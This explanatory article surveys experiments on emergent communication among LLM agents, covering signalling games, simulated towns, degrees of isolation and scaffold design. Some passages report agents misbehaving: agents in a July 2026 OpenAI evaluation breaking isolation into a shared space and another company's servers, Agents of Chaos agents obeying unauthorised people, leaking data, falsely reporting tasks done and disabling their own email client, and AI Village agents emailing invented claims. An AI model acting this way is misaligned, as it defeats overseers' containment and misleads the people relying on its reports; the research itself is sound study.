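# Isolated multi-agent experiments for studying emergent communication between AI agents

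## What are isolated multi-agent experiments, and where do they come from?

In an isolated multi-agent experiment, researchers put several AI agents into a closed computer environment, let them act without human direction, and record their exchanges. They usually do this to study emergent communication, meaning communication whose occurrence, conventions or structure the experimenter did not specify. The method draws on the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis of convention and on about a decade of work on neural networks that had to invent a language from nothing. Since 2023, researchers have mostly run these experiments with language models.

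Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) describe one such run in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. They started five copies of one language model in a coding environment with no network access. Each copy had a private workspace and eight hidden mathematical functions. It could query each function a limited number of times, choosing the input values and seeing the outputs, and then had to write code that predicted the outputs for new inputs. The prompt also described a shared message board and the two commands for reading it and posting to it. It did not mention other agents or ask for cooperation, and each copy's score depended only on its own predictions. The copies worked in parallel, each at its own pace, for at most 160 steps. When all had stopped, the researchers scored the code and checked the log to see which copies had posted to the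 board and which had read it. Copies of some models posted around 30 messages per run in total, while copies of others posted none.

### Agents, scaffolds and runs

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can read its surroundings, use tools and act repeatedly without a person prompting each step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, provides the prompts, memory, tools, turn order and rules. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between connected agents, when an agent replies without using a tool, the scaffold keeps the session going by sending it an automatic message that ends "Please continue."

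The same scaffold starts each agent with a "wakeup prompt", in which the agent reads that it is connected to a named partner and may send messages. If the agent then says hello, the greeting may be due more to the prompt than to anything that happened between the agents. A result caused by the prompts, tools or software rather than by the interaction under study is a scaffold artefact, and most disputes about these experiments are about whether a result is one.

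The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent loses whatever falls outside it unless the scaffold stores that text and brings it back. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) showed each agent only the last 20 exchanges of a game and let some agents keep a notebook of up to 150 words. Agents without a notebook had no record of earlier exchanges.

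A run is one complete execution of an experiment from a fixed starting state. Researchers must repeat whole runs to learn how often something happens. Counting agents or messages within a run is not enough, because the agents influence one another, and a slogan that 40 of them repeat may have started with one. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran each of their set-ups several times in *Emergence World*, a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The specific numbers varied between runs, but the broad outcome for each set-up stayed the same.

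### Three things that go by one name

People use "emergent communication" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them tells you little about the others.

Unprompted communication means messages between agents that nobody told to communicate. The messages can be in ordinary English. Whether they count as unprompted depends on the agents' instructions, so the evidence has to include the full prompts and tool descriptions, along with counts of how many agents wrote messages and how many read them. Communication can also be unprompted to different degrees. Eichhorn and colleagues call posting on their board "voluntary" because the prompt announced the board without telling anyone to use it. In a stricter version, they removed the board and left a shared folder that the instructions never mentioned. The folder held a note from a fictitious agent asking for data. Communication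 in this version is closer to unprompted, though the note still encourages agents to reply.

A shared convention is a word, phrase or format that a group comes to use with the same local meaning. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises the account in Lewis's book *Convention*, arguably still the received view in philosophy, as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. In a coordination problem, members gain by fitting their choices together. Such conventions are also arbitrary, because a different regularity would have worked as well. So an experimenter needs to show that several agents use the form in the same way, and ideally that other runs settled on other forms. If every run produces the same abbreviation, the model more likely learned it from its training text. Experimenters commonly test for conventions with the naming game, in which agents succeed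 by choosing the same name for a thing.

A new code is a signalling system with meanings or combination rules that outsiders cannot recover from ordinary language alone. In the game that Talebirad and colleagues set up, for example, one sender came to use "A B A" for a small red circle, a meaning that no reader could work out from knowing English. To establish a new code, a researcher has to show that the messages carry information (the receiver does better with them than by guessing) and that a competent outsider who has not seen the agents' history fails to read them.

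Whether agents were told to invent a language and whether humans can read it are separate questions. The agents of Talebirad and colleagues built codes because the prompt told the sender to develop consistent conventions and forbade natural language. The agents of Eichhorn and colleagues had no such instructions, and their posts were readable enough for the researchers to have a language model sort them with a standard scheme for labelling dialogue. Readers cannot tell from a headline like Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) whether anyone had asked the chatbots to invent something, or whether "baffled" means that people tried and failed to decode the messages.

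An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how the labels apply outside the laboratory. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during an evaluation found a shared space and, without instruction, used it as a message board. In Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), the researchers behind GlossoGen, a platform for experiments on agent communication, cite the case as a prominent example of agent language development because the agents developed shorthands and conventions. The case as they describe it fits the labels of unprompted communication and shared conventions. Shorthand alone is not a new code, since engineers who work together produce plenty of it and outsiders can usually work it out.

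### Signalling games and agents without language

Lewis also supplied the game that most later experiments adapt. A sender sees the state of the world and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and then acts, and both win if the act suits the state. Suppose the sender can see whether it is raining and has a red flag and a blue one, while the receiver is indoors and must choose an umbrella or a sun hat. Red for rain and blue for sun works perfectly, but so does the reverse, and nothing about the flags favours either. The pair can also get stuck if the sender always waves red and the receiver ignores the flags, because neither can do better by changing alone. They then win half the time if rain and sun are equally likely. A pair that settles on one of the two perfect codes has given the flags a meaning without agreeing on it in words.

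The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of objects and messages. One version of the game by Talebirad and colleagues has eight objects and 27 possible three-letter messages, so there are roughly 90 billion ways to give every object its own message.

From about 2016, researchers had deep neural networks play such games. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) survey this work in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* and find that the Lewis game is by far the most common task. In the referential version, the receiver must pick the right object from a set, and in the reconstruction version, it must rebuild the object from the message. Galke and Raviv (2024) explain in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* that these agents began with random parameters and no list of words, so their first messages were noise. Training then adjusted the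 networks towards whatever had led to success, and over many rounds the agents developed a protocol.

The protocols often looked strange. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, but the networks used the full message length available for everything. Nothing penalised senders for length, and longer messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, because an alphabet of *k* symbols allows only *k* one-symbol messages but *kⁿ* messages of *n* symbols. The human pattern appeared only when researchers penalised long messages and pushed receivers to guess early. Bailey and colleagues note that such protocols may not even contain "words" in the familiar sense.

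### Simulated societies

Language models led to a different kind of experiment, in which the agents already know a language and the researcher observes how they behave as a society. The two best-known early examples used models that have long been out of date.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT in a small game town called Smallville. The town was a closed sandbox, an environment whose agents cannot reach outside networks, though the model may run on a provider's servers. Each agent started with a one-paragraph biography. An agent's full history would not fit in the context window, so the scaffold scored every stored memory for recency, importance and relevance and put only the top-scoring ones into the prompt.

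The researchers planted two pieces of news, one agent's plan for a Valentine's Day party and another's candidacy for mayor, and let the town run for two game days. At the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. The researchers traced what each agent knew back to a conversation in its memory. Five of the 12 invited agents came to the party. The share of the 300 possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

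That is good evidence that information travels through a population of agents, but weak evidence of emergent communication in any of the three senses. The agents spoke plain English throughout, and the scaffold was built to start conversations between agents who met. Their training also influenced what they said. For example, one agent described her neighbour, named Adam Smith, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

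*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, moved the idea into the video game Minecraft and scaled it up to 1,000 agents, which strained the server and left some agents unresponsive. The findings on culture therefore come from a single run with 500 agents. Different topics became popular in different towns, such as environmental themes in one and pranks in another. The team also planted 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and counted converts by keyword. The count was still rising after two hours. The measure was generous because an agent that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert, even if it was talking about food.

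### What changed when agents arrived with language

The networks in the older signalling games started with no language, whereas today's agents have been trained on an enormous amount of human text. This human-language prior (the vocabulary, habits and stories a model brings from training) changes what an experiment can show. *Project Sid* lists among its limitations that agents built on models trained on human knowledge cannot simulate the emergence of communication systems from scratch. Bailey and colleagues make a related argument about compositionality, the property that lets speakers combine meaningful parts into larger meanings. They argue that a language model has already learned from compositional text, so it can't help explain why a neural network would come to represent the world compositionally.

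As a result, what counts as a finding has changed. Randomly initialised networks started from noise, so any regular link between signal and object was notable. A pretrained agent already produces fluent English, so the interesting observation is a departure from it. Even then, only part of the system is new. Talebirad and colleagues describe the result of their game as a mapping from arbitrary signals onto an "already structured meaning space". Their agents had to invent the code, but they already had the concepts of red, circle and small.

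The older agents learned by changing their parameters, but the language models in the newer game had frozen parameters. Whatever they learned was stored in the recent exchanges and notes that the scaffold fed back to them, so deleting that text would erase the convention.

Pretrained agents are still worth studying, even though they reveal little about how language began. Companies now deploy them in teams, so it matters in practice whether those teams drift away from readable language. Schmidt Sciences points out that researchers currently monitor agents largely by reading what they write, which stops working if people can't understand the writing.

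### Why long runs, and why closed ones

Akkil and colleagues compare most agent evaluations to exams, with a discrete task, a clean environment, and a score within minutes or hours. Such evaluations miss anything that takes time to develop, including conventions. In the signalling game of Talebirad and colleagues, agents that remembered only the last 20 exchanges picked the right object 40 per cent of the time in the first 50 rounds and 66 per cent in the last 50 of 200. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. A researcher who stopped at round 50 would have missed most of the code the agents developed. Larger social effects seem to take days. Akkil and colleagues started several towns that differed only in the underlying model, and the towns had visibly diverged within the first week.

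Their towns were not closed, however. The agents received live weather and news and could search the internet, and Akkil and colleagues accept that they therefore cannot cleanly attribute long-run behaviour to any single internal feedback loop. This is a serious problem for studying communication, because a new phrase that appears on day nine may have come from a news site. Closing the environment removes that explanation, though the phrase could still come from the training data. GlossoGen is a self-contained platform whose agents, by default, cannot execute code or access anything outside it.

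Short tests are still useful because researchers can afford to repeat them. Simulating two game days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars and took several days, and a study at that price may end up with only one run. Forty short runs can show how often a convention forms and which change to the scaffold prevents it, but only a long run can show what the agents do with the convention a week later.

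## What does isolation mean, and what does it achieve?

Researchers call very different set-ups "isolated", and the strictest is an air gap. CNSS (2015), the glossary of the US government's Committee on National Security Systems, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data "only manually, under human control". The wording comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

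Data can cross an air gap only if somebody carries it. This helps experimenters, because whoever brings in the model, the software and the starting files can record everything that goes in.

TechTarget's *air gapping*, a trade-press guide, uses the term more loosely. It includes "logical" air gaps, in which measures such as encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. Those systems would not meet the CNSS definition.

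### Four degrees of isolation

In the strictest form of isolation, researchers run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on machines with no network connection, a setup known as an air gap. No substantial published study of communication between agents appears to have done this. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) is among the closest. It ran open-source models directly on graphics processors and gave each agent a fixed random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices) so that others could reproduce the experiments. A machine running a model this way may still be online, so this setup alone is not an air gap.

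Most of the experiments described so far, including Smallville, used a closed sandbox with a hosted model. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) placed a single agent in "complete isolation from system resources", which cut it off from the computer it ran on but not from the internet or people. The agent could act only through a few controlled tools. It was tested with six proprietary models, all run remotely, and could message a human operator, who gave minimal replies. Messages averaged between 0.7 and 8.3 per run, depending on the model.

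A simulated world with live outside data is more open again. Emergence World, with its real weather and news, is the main example.

In the least isolated experiments, agents work on the internet among people. The longest-running is the AI Village, which the British non-profit AI Digest started on 1 April 2025 with four agents. When Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents running eight hours a day. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to note down what to remember, and those notes go into its next session, so its memory can build up over many months.

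The staff usually set the agents a new goal each week, such as organising an event, and send perhaps one to four more messages to steer them. At first, viewers could also write in the chat, but the team later closed it to them. Binksmith describes the agents' strategies since then as "probably their own invention", with the qualification that the agents still browse the web and receive emails from strangers.

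For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in February 2026 and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server), an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own operating instructions.

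The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent had promised to keep a secret for someone other than its owner but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it disabled its own email client.

The study is good evidence that such failures happen, which was its aim, but it does not estimate how often. It is much weaker evidence about what agents do among themselves, because people started most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them act without being prompted.

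### Containment and control of inputs

Isolation contains the agents, which protects the outside world from them. It also controls their inputs, so a researcher can attribute an expression to the agents' interaction and not to a web page or a visitor.

A set-up can have containment or control of inputs without having both. Shapira and colleagues describe their agents as running in an isolated server environment. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers and files, but containment was only partial because the agents could still send email. The study did not control inputs at all, because it was testing the effects of outside input.

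The AI Village has tightened containment but left inputs open. In late 2025 its staff discovered that agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others, most containing invented claims. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. Agents now need staff approval to contact a person, but not to answer people who write to them or to contact AI agents outside the Village. Outside phrases and ideas can therefore still get in.

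Suppose a town like Emergence World receives a news story about a power shortage that uses the phrase "load shedding". Two days later, six of the ten agents say "load shedding" when they skip a meeting to save energy. This looks like a shared convention. In a closed town, either the model learned this use in training, or one agent coined it and the others picked it up. With the news feed running, the six agents may each have read the story and independently made the same fairly obvious joke. In that case, the researcher would mistake the effect of a shared news story for the spread of a phrase between agents.

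Comparing several towns does not show whether agents invented a phrase or took it from the news if every town receives the same news. Akkil and colleagues gave all five of their towns the same news schedule. This was sensible for comparing models, because differences in the news could not then explain differences between towns. But a phrase that came from the news could appear in all five towns and might look like five independent inventions. Searching the logs for the phrase would help, since the platform records every tool call, but an agent may have taken the idea from a story and reworded it. Repeating the run with the news feed off, which the platform allows, would be a cleaner test.

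Even a small input can have large effects. Cognizant (2026) describes an experiment in TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents leave written documents for one another. The researchers planted one text, a satirical scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but it started what Cognizant calls a new religion. The researchers knew where the religion came from because they had planted the text. If a visitor had left it there without a record, they might well have reported that the agents had invented a religion.

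### Separating the agents from one another

Besides isolating the group from the outside, a researcher can separately choose to isolate the agents from each other. Experiments on emergent communication usually isolate the group but leave its members connected. Isolating the members too provides a baseline of what each agent writes when it has no contact with the others.

A baseline of separated agents matters because copies of one model may produce the same abbreviation without exchanging messages. If separated agents produce it as often as connected ones, interaction did not create it.

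Eichhorn and colleagues ran a condition of this sort, which they call "isolation", alongside their message board. It showed how well each model did the task alone. "Isolation" here refers to the agents' separation from one another, since the coding environment had no network access with or without the board.

The AI Village team made a similar comparison during a contest to play the most games in a week. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied their choices and scored more than they would have alone. When the team repeated the contest without the shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it chose. This is decent evidence that the chat caused the copying. This kind of comparison is still valid when agents have internet access, as long as they have it in both versions.

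Both barriers can fail in the same incident. According to Schmidt Sciences, the agents in the OpenAI case of July 2026 got into another company's servers and also shared a message board.

### What to check before and during a run

A researcher needs to know more than that the agents "had no internet access". There are five things to verify before the experiment starts and monitor until it ends.

- Network access. The researcher should list every outside source that the agents, their tools or the model can draw on, including any web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers. The log should then record every attempted connection, successful or not.
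- Shared storage. Any folder, document or code repository that two agents can open is a channel between them. The AI Village usually splits its chat into two rooms, one for the most capable models and one for the rest, but the agents keep all their projects in one shared account on the code-hosting site GitHub. They also leave notes there for their future selves. Chat transcripts alone would miss all of this.
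- Updates. A change to the model or scaffold partway through splits a run in two. In *Agents of Chaos*, scheduled tasks often failed until an OpenClaw upgrade fixed them, so the agents' apparent lack of initiative before and after that date is not the same observation. The paper puts the upgrade on 10 February, while the project's website, credited to Shapira et al. (2026), puts it on 8 February.
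- Human access. The record should show who could write to the agents, and when. This is easy to get wrong even for the people in charge. Binksmith writes that viewers could post in the Village chat from April to August 2025, whereas Tekofsky describes the agents as working without humans in the chat from July. Anyone studying that summer's messages would have to settle the date from the logs.
- State left from earlier runs. Akkil and colleagues started every town with empty memories and neutral relationships. The AI Village deliberately does the opposite, and even a retired agent can return with its memory intact. One agent there, running on Gemini 2.5, kept noting its own misclicks as software bugs and so came to expect more bugs. Tekofsky points out that nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have done the same.

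### What isolation costs

A strict air gap rules out proprietary frontier models, because their developers offer them over the internet and do not release the parameters. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, it would have excluded two of the six agents, Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The other four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that researchers with enough hardware could in principle run offline.

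Doug and Mira also produced the study's most interesting unprompted communication. After a researcher made the same suspicious request to each of them separately, Doug warned Mira about the pattern, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. In an air-gapped version of the study, researchers could have observed something similar only if the open-weight agents had done it too.

Hosted models give researchers access to frontier systems, but the provider can then affect the results. Quinn, one of the Kimi agents, returned cut-off replies and an "unknown error" when people raised politically sensitive topics. Shapira and colleagues attributed this to the provider's content restrictions. In a study of communication, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of such a filter for an agent's decision to say nothing.

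No barrier, not even an air gap, removes what a model learned from human language in training. A model may also have learned from earlier experiments. AI Digest has released more than a year of AI Village transcripts to researchers, and if that data ends up in training text, future agents may start their first run already knowing how earlier agents talked to each other.

### The case for open settings

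The people who run open settings know that they are giving up experimental control. Tekofsky calls the AI Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment" and advises caution about generalising from it, partly because it has only one copy of each model, with one history. She argues that it is still worth running because standard tests measure narrow skills and don't show what an agent will do with a computer, internet access and a goal like raising money for charity. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Binksmith compares the project to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can enter and study.

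Akkil and colleagues write that real deployments respond to events that no operator planned, which a fully closed simulation cannot reproduce. Shapira and colleagues argue that existing safety tests are often too constrained, and that one counterexample is enough to show a vulnerability.

One case is enough to show that an agent can leak an email, but it is much weaker evidence of where a phrase came from, because a claim about origin has to rule out the other possible origins, and an open setting has many. An open setting also does not guarantee realism. By late 2025, AI Village agents often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation, and one running on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the date "in this simulation" in its reasoning.

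Some findings need real outsiders. Kozobarich describes how the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and pitched it to charities. Heifer International sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful and wrote this into their memories. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The outside input was one email that anyone can look up, so the episode shows fairly clearly how a group's notes can distort a message.

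Other episodes from the AI Village had little to do with the internet. In a game the agents built together, each of them secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the shared code. DeepSeek decided that the uneven indentation in GPT-5's code was a secret message. It converted the spaces into the letters E and G, got "EGGEEEGEEGGEEG" and treated this as a possible hidden signature. There was no message, but the group voted GPT-5 out. A closed group playing the same game for long enough could have made the same mistake, and researchers would not have had to check whether a visitor had suggested it.

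## How is a long unscripted session set up?

In an unscripted session, nobody steers the agents after the start. The researchers decide beforehand who takes part, what the agents read first, how they can reach one another, what they remember and when the run ends. Each of these choices can produce or suppress communication. Except where noted, the multi-agent studies below used closed sandboxes. Most ran on hosted models.

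### Agents and models

Two agents are enough for a signalling game, but a word can spread through a group only if a third agent picks it up. In a larger group, a word can spread further, but the agents' memories also fill faster.

Many studies use copies of one model. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that copies share training and habits, which may make it easier for them to find one another and agree on a format. Some of the models they tested stayed silent among copies of themselves, and nobody knows whether they would have answered a post from a different model.

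A different problem in mixed groups is that some models write far more than others. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared text store. In pilot runs, Claude produced 3.7 times as much text as Kimi and 7.2 times as much as Gemini. For the main runs, they cut each agent's writing allowance by three quarters, to 5,000 characters per cycle. Without a limit like this, vocabulary that seems to belong to the group may come mostly from one model.

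### Opening prompt and roles

Jones and Hauert started their agents with the instruction "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" Without the last three words, agents tended to check their inbox and the store, find both empty and conclude that there was nothing to do. When the researchers tried "Research create play!" instead, runs tended to begin with project management or imitation academic papers.

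A routine instruction about how to work can matter as much. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store, which the prompt presented as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each had half of the numbers for one calculation, so neither could finish alone. The prompt never mentioned other agents, but it included the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs with that clause and in 1 of 50 without it. A second, independently built version of the experiment gave the same figures.

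The log shows that every agent looked at the store on its first step, when the store was still empty, and then saved its own half of the calculation. The clause made the agents look again, and by then the partner's number was there. They still communicated without being told to, but this depended almost entirely on one sentence in the prompt.

Sometimes the content of a sentence added to a prompt hardly matters. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested whether coding agents solve more tasks when the prompt states their budget. They solved 4.4 percentage points more of the tasks than agents with a bare prompt, but no more than agents whose prompt contained a sentence with no useful content. So if a researcher adds a line about a message board and the agents behave differently, the researcher can't assume that the board caused the change.

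Roles are a stronger form of the same influence. The 20 priests in Project Sid spread their parody religion because the researchers had given them that job. In *Agora-12*, a survival game for 12 agents, researchers swapped roles while controlling for position. Agents running on the small model Mistral 7B survived 95 per cent of the time as "citizens" and 15 per cent as "merchants". A role also brings its own vocabulary, so if agents cast as merchants start to talk about prices and credit, they probably learned to do so from stories about merchants.

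### Turn order and channels

Some scaffolds let every agent run at its own pace. The order in which agents read and write then depends partly on how fast the model's provider responds, and one agent may finish before another has written anything. In most runs by Eichhorn and colleagues with Claude Fable 5.1, the agents checked the empty board, worked alone and posted a summary at the end. When all agents had the same functions and could query each function 16 or 32 times, no other agent read any of these posts, so counting messages would wrongly suggest that the agents had communicated.

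Fixed turns avoid this, but whoever speaks first can set the topic and the terms for everyone else. As a compromise, *TerraLingua*, the simulated world in which agents leave documents for one another, collects every agent's chosen action and then carries them out in random order.

The channel also determines how much effort an agent must make to hear from others. An agent can't overlook a message that the scaffold puts in its prompt, but it can easily ignore an inbox. In the runs by Jones and Hauert, Gemini read its inbox about a quarter of the time, while Claude and Kimi read theirs more than 80 per cent of the time. If the scaffold had delivered messages automatically, Gemini would have looked much more sociable.

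A researcher can find out what a channel contributes by removing only the sharing and keeping everything else the same. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a truly private store with the same commands. The two agents that needed each other's numbers both reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store (47 in the second version of the experiment), but in none with private stores.

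### What the agents remember

If ten agents each send a 150-token message every five minutes for 16 days (a token is a word or part of a word), they send 2,880 messages a day and 46,080 in total, or about 6.9 million tokens. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that Jones and Hauert used, can take in about a million tokens at once (its context window). The messages alone would fill this window on the third day, without counting prompts, tool results and the agents' own reasoning. After that, an agent could see at most the last 2.3 days of messages, which would be about a seventh of the conversation by the end. If the scaffold showed only the last 20 messages, the agent would see the last ten minutes.

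Once a run outgrows the context window, the memory system determines which conventions survive. The agents will keep a name that they use every hour, but they will lose one that they coin on day one and don't need again until day six, unless the scaffold has saved it.

Talebirad and colleagues compared five memory systems in their signalling game, with two agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. Every agent saw the last 20 exchanges, and four of the five systems added something more. The game had eight objects and 27 possible messages. The figures below are the share of rounds in which the receiver picked the right object, averaged over three runs of 200 rounds. Guessing would score 0.25.

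| What the scaffold added | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.400 | 0.660 |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 0.553 | 0.653 |
| Private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 0.393 | 0.527 |
| The same list plus a note for general rules | 0.500 | 0.460 |
| Public table of messages that had worked | 0.720 | 0.827 |

The public table did best, but it is the least interesting result for studying conventions, because the software compiled it from successful rounds and both agents looked up the answers in it. Talebirad and colleagues therefore left it out of their analysis of language structure. The private lists did badly because old entries piled up and contradicted newer ones. The extra note was meant to hold insights about the code, but by round 30 it had become a fixed restatement of the prompt.

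The private notebook gave its most reliable result with 25 possible messages, each made of two letters from an alphabet of five. Over the last 50 rounds, the receiver was right 86.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across three runs. Agents with only the last 20 exchanges were right 74.7% of the time. With 64 possible messages, accuracy was 76.0% with the notebook and 58.0% with only the last 20 exchanges, though the scores varied more between runs.

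With exactly eight messages for the eight objects, the notebook no longer gave an advantage, and both systems averaged 0.542 over eight runs. If the sender uses one message for two objects early on and there are spare messages, the pair can recover by moving one object to a spare. With only eight messages, a perfect code needs all of them, so both agents had to discover the one left unused, which they rarely did.

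Talebirad and colleagues tested whether a longer window could replace a notebook. With 64 messages, doubling the window from 20 exchanges to 40 left the score at 0.52, while agents with a notebook and only the last ten exchanges reached 0.94. This suggests that agents need to write down their conclusions, and that more raw history is a poor substitute. The evidence is thin, however, because each setting was run only once. The first table also shows no advantage for the notebook at the end of the game, although it led by 0.767 to 0.640 in rounds 101–150. A possible reason, based on the notebooks, is that some senders kept reassigning old messages to new objects, which made what the receiver had learned wrong.

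More history can prevent agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 agents played a naming game in which each could meet only three neighbours. Two neighbours at a time each chose one of ten letters and won points if their letters matched. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. Across 432 runs, longer memory left more competing letters in use at the end. In networks with short paths between agents, the share of matching choices over the last 50 rounds fell from 0.996 with a memory of two meetings to 0.852 with ten. In more clustered networks, it fell less, from 0.942 to 0.891.

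The likely reason is that agents with long memories keep taking account of choices that their neighbours have since abandoned. This fits the notebook result, because an agent can leave those old choices out of a notebook. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly old model, but two other models shown a sample of the same histories made the same choice about 95 per cent of the time.

Jones and Hauert went further and removed nearly all of the agents' private memory. Their runs lasted 100 cycles, and only inbox messages and text in the shared store carried over from one cycle to the next. The software replaced letters and digits in both at random, with a probability that rose as the text aged, and deleted each text after about 16 cycles.

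Some expressions stayed in use after the texts that first contained them were gone. In all ten runs, the researchers looked for unusual terms that the agents used at least ten times over 20 cycles or more, with no gap longer than ten cycles. Invented names lasted longest, and some stayed in use for almost the whole run. They lasted only because agents kept reading old text and copying the names into new text. The researchers also separated terms that appeared in several runs, which may be habits of the models, from terms that appeared in only one.

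The experiment shows that a group can maintain a vocabulary in this way. As Jones and Hauert acknowledge, it doesn't show that decay causes agents to do so, because they ran no version without decay. The form of the decay may also have influenced what survived. The titles of stored texts stayed intact until deletion, and in two runs the agents created hundreds of descriptive titles and seemed to use the list of titles as a memory. Punctuation also stayed intact, and in one run the agents invented terms based on it. This may be a coincidence, and running a version that also corrupts punctuation would be an easy way to check.

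Memory affects how much agents communicate. *Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's own past and its peers as two sources of the same information. An agent that remembers more may need to ask less, and a message can supply what an agent has forgotten. If a better memory system leads to fewer messages, the agents haven't necessarily become less cooperative.

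### Tools and incentives

Agents read a tool's description before they use it, so the description can act as an instruction. Akkil and colleagues gave the agents of Emergence World, an open environment with live news and internet access, more than 120 tools. In the study by Jones and Hauert, the tool descriptions were longer than the prompts. They were mostly neutral, but one included the phrase "Discover agents you can collaborate with". The paper describes the agents as cooperating spontaneously, but that description revealed that other agents existed and suggested collaborating with them.

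An agent can't communicate if the software that reads its replies rejects them. Abrahamsson and colleagues required each reply to follow a set format. In the second version of their experiment, 49 of 50 runs with GPT-5.4 were unusable because the software rejected replies, although the same model had read other agents' entries in all 50 runs of the first version. Counting the rejected replies as silence would have led to the wrong conclusion about the model.

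Incentives include anything that gives agents a reason to speak or stay quiet. The arithmetic task rewarded agents for using each other's numbers, since two of them could not succeed otherwise. In *Agora-12*, an agent could either trade, speak, rest or move on each turn, so speaking used up a turn in which it could have traded for the energy it needed to survive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), an agent could send a message in addition to its action, so message counts from the two worlds are not comparable.

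*TerraLingua* also shows that encouraging creativity can shorten a population's survival. When the prompt urged agents to be creative, they wrote an average of 9.6 documents each but neglected to gather food, and the population died out after about 108 time steps. With minimal guidance, they wrote 5.3 documents each and the population lasted about 1,671 steps. These averages come from only five runs per version, and the lifespans varied widely, but the difference is large.

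### Length, stopping and human intervention

A run can end after a fixed time, when the agents finish, or when a particular event occurs, such as the population dying out. The stopping rule affects what the researcher counts. A *TerraLingua* run stopped after 3,000 steps or at extinction, whichever came first, so a population that lasted longer had more time to write. Its total number of documents is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how long it lasted.

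The worst rule for ending a session is to stop when the result looks good. Agreement between agents rises and falls, so a researcher who waits for a peak will usually find one. In the notebook runs with 27 messages, a researcher who stopped at round 150 would have concluded that the notebook helped, but by round 200 there was no difference. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert fixed the length of their runs at 1,600 rounds, based on how long earlier naming games had taken to settle. Within the first 200 rounds, the typical run was down to three letters or fewer, but only a minority had reached one.

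Researchers also need to decide beforehand when a person may step in, because a message from the operator can introduce a word or a goal. Stopping a run also counts as intervention. Abrahamsson and colleagues allowed an operator to stop a run after a safety alert, though no alert came. When a batch of runs was interrupted for another reason, such as the operator's computer going to sleep, they discarded the whole batch and ran a new one from a fresh starting state, so that nobody could keep only the half that looked promising.

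### When the set-up supplies the result

AI Ludens, a small project run by one person with several AI models as analysts, nearly published a finding that its own prompts had created. Its early survival experiments, run in Korean and English versions, gave 12 agents a limited supply of energy. All the Korean-language agents died, while 58 per cent of the English-language agents survived. According to *Research Log* (2026), the project's diary, the team celebrated the result as evidence that language shapes AI behaviour, then compared the prompts and found that the English one contained more advice on how to survive.

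The same mistake could easily distort a study of communication. Agents that live longer have more time to talk and develop shared expressions, so the English-language group might have seemed better at forming conventions. In the project's later analysis of 60 runs with four models, language on its own had no statistically significant effect on survival. Starting location, which the team had treated as background, had the largest effect. Of the agents that started in the market, 49.5 per cent survived, compared with 6.9 per cent of those that started in the plaza.

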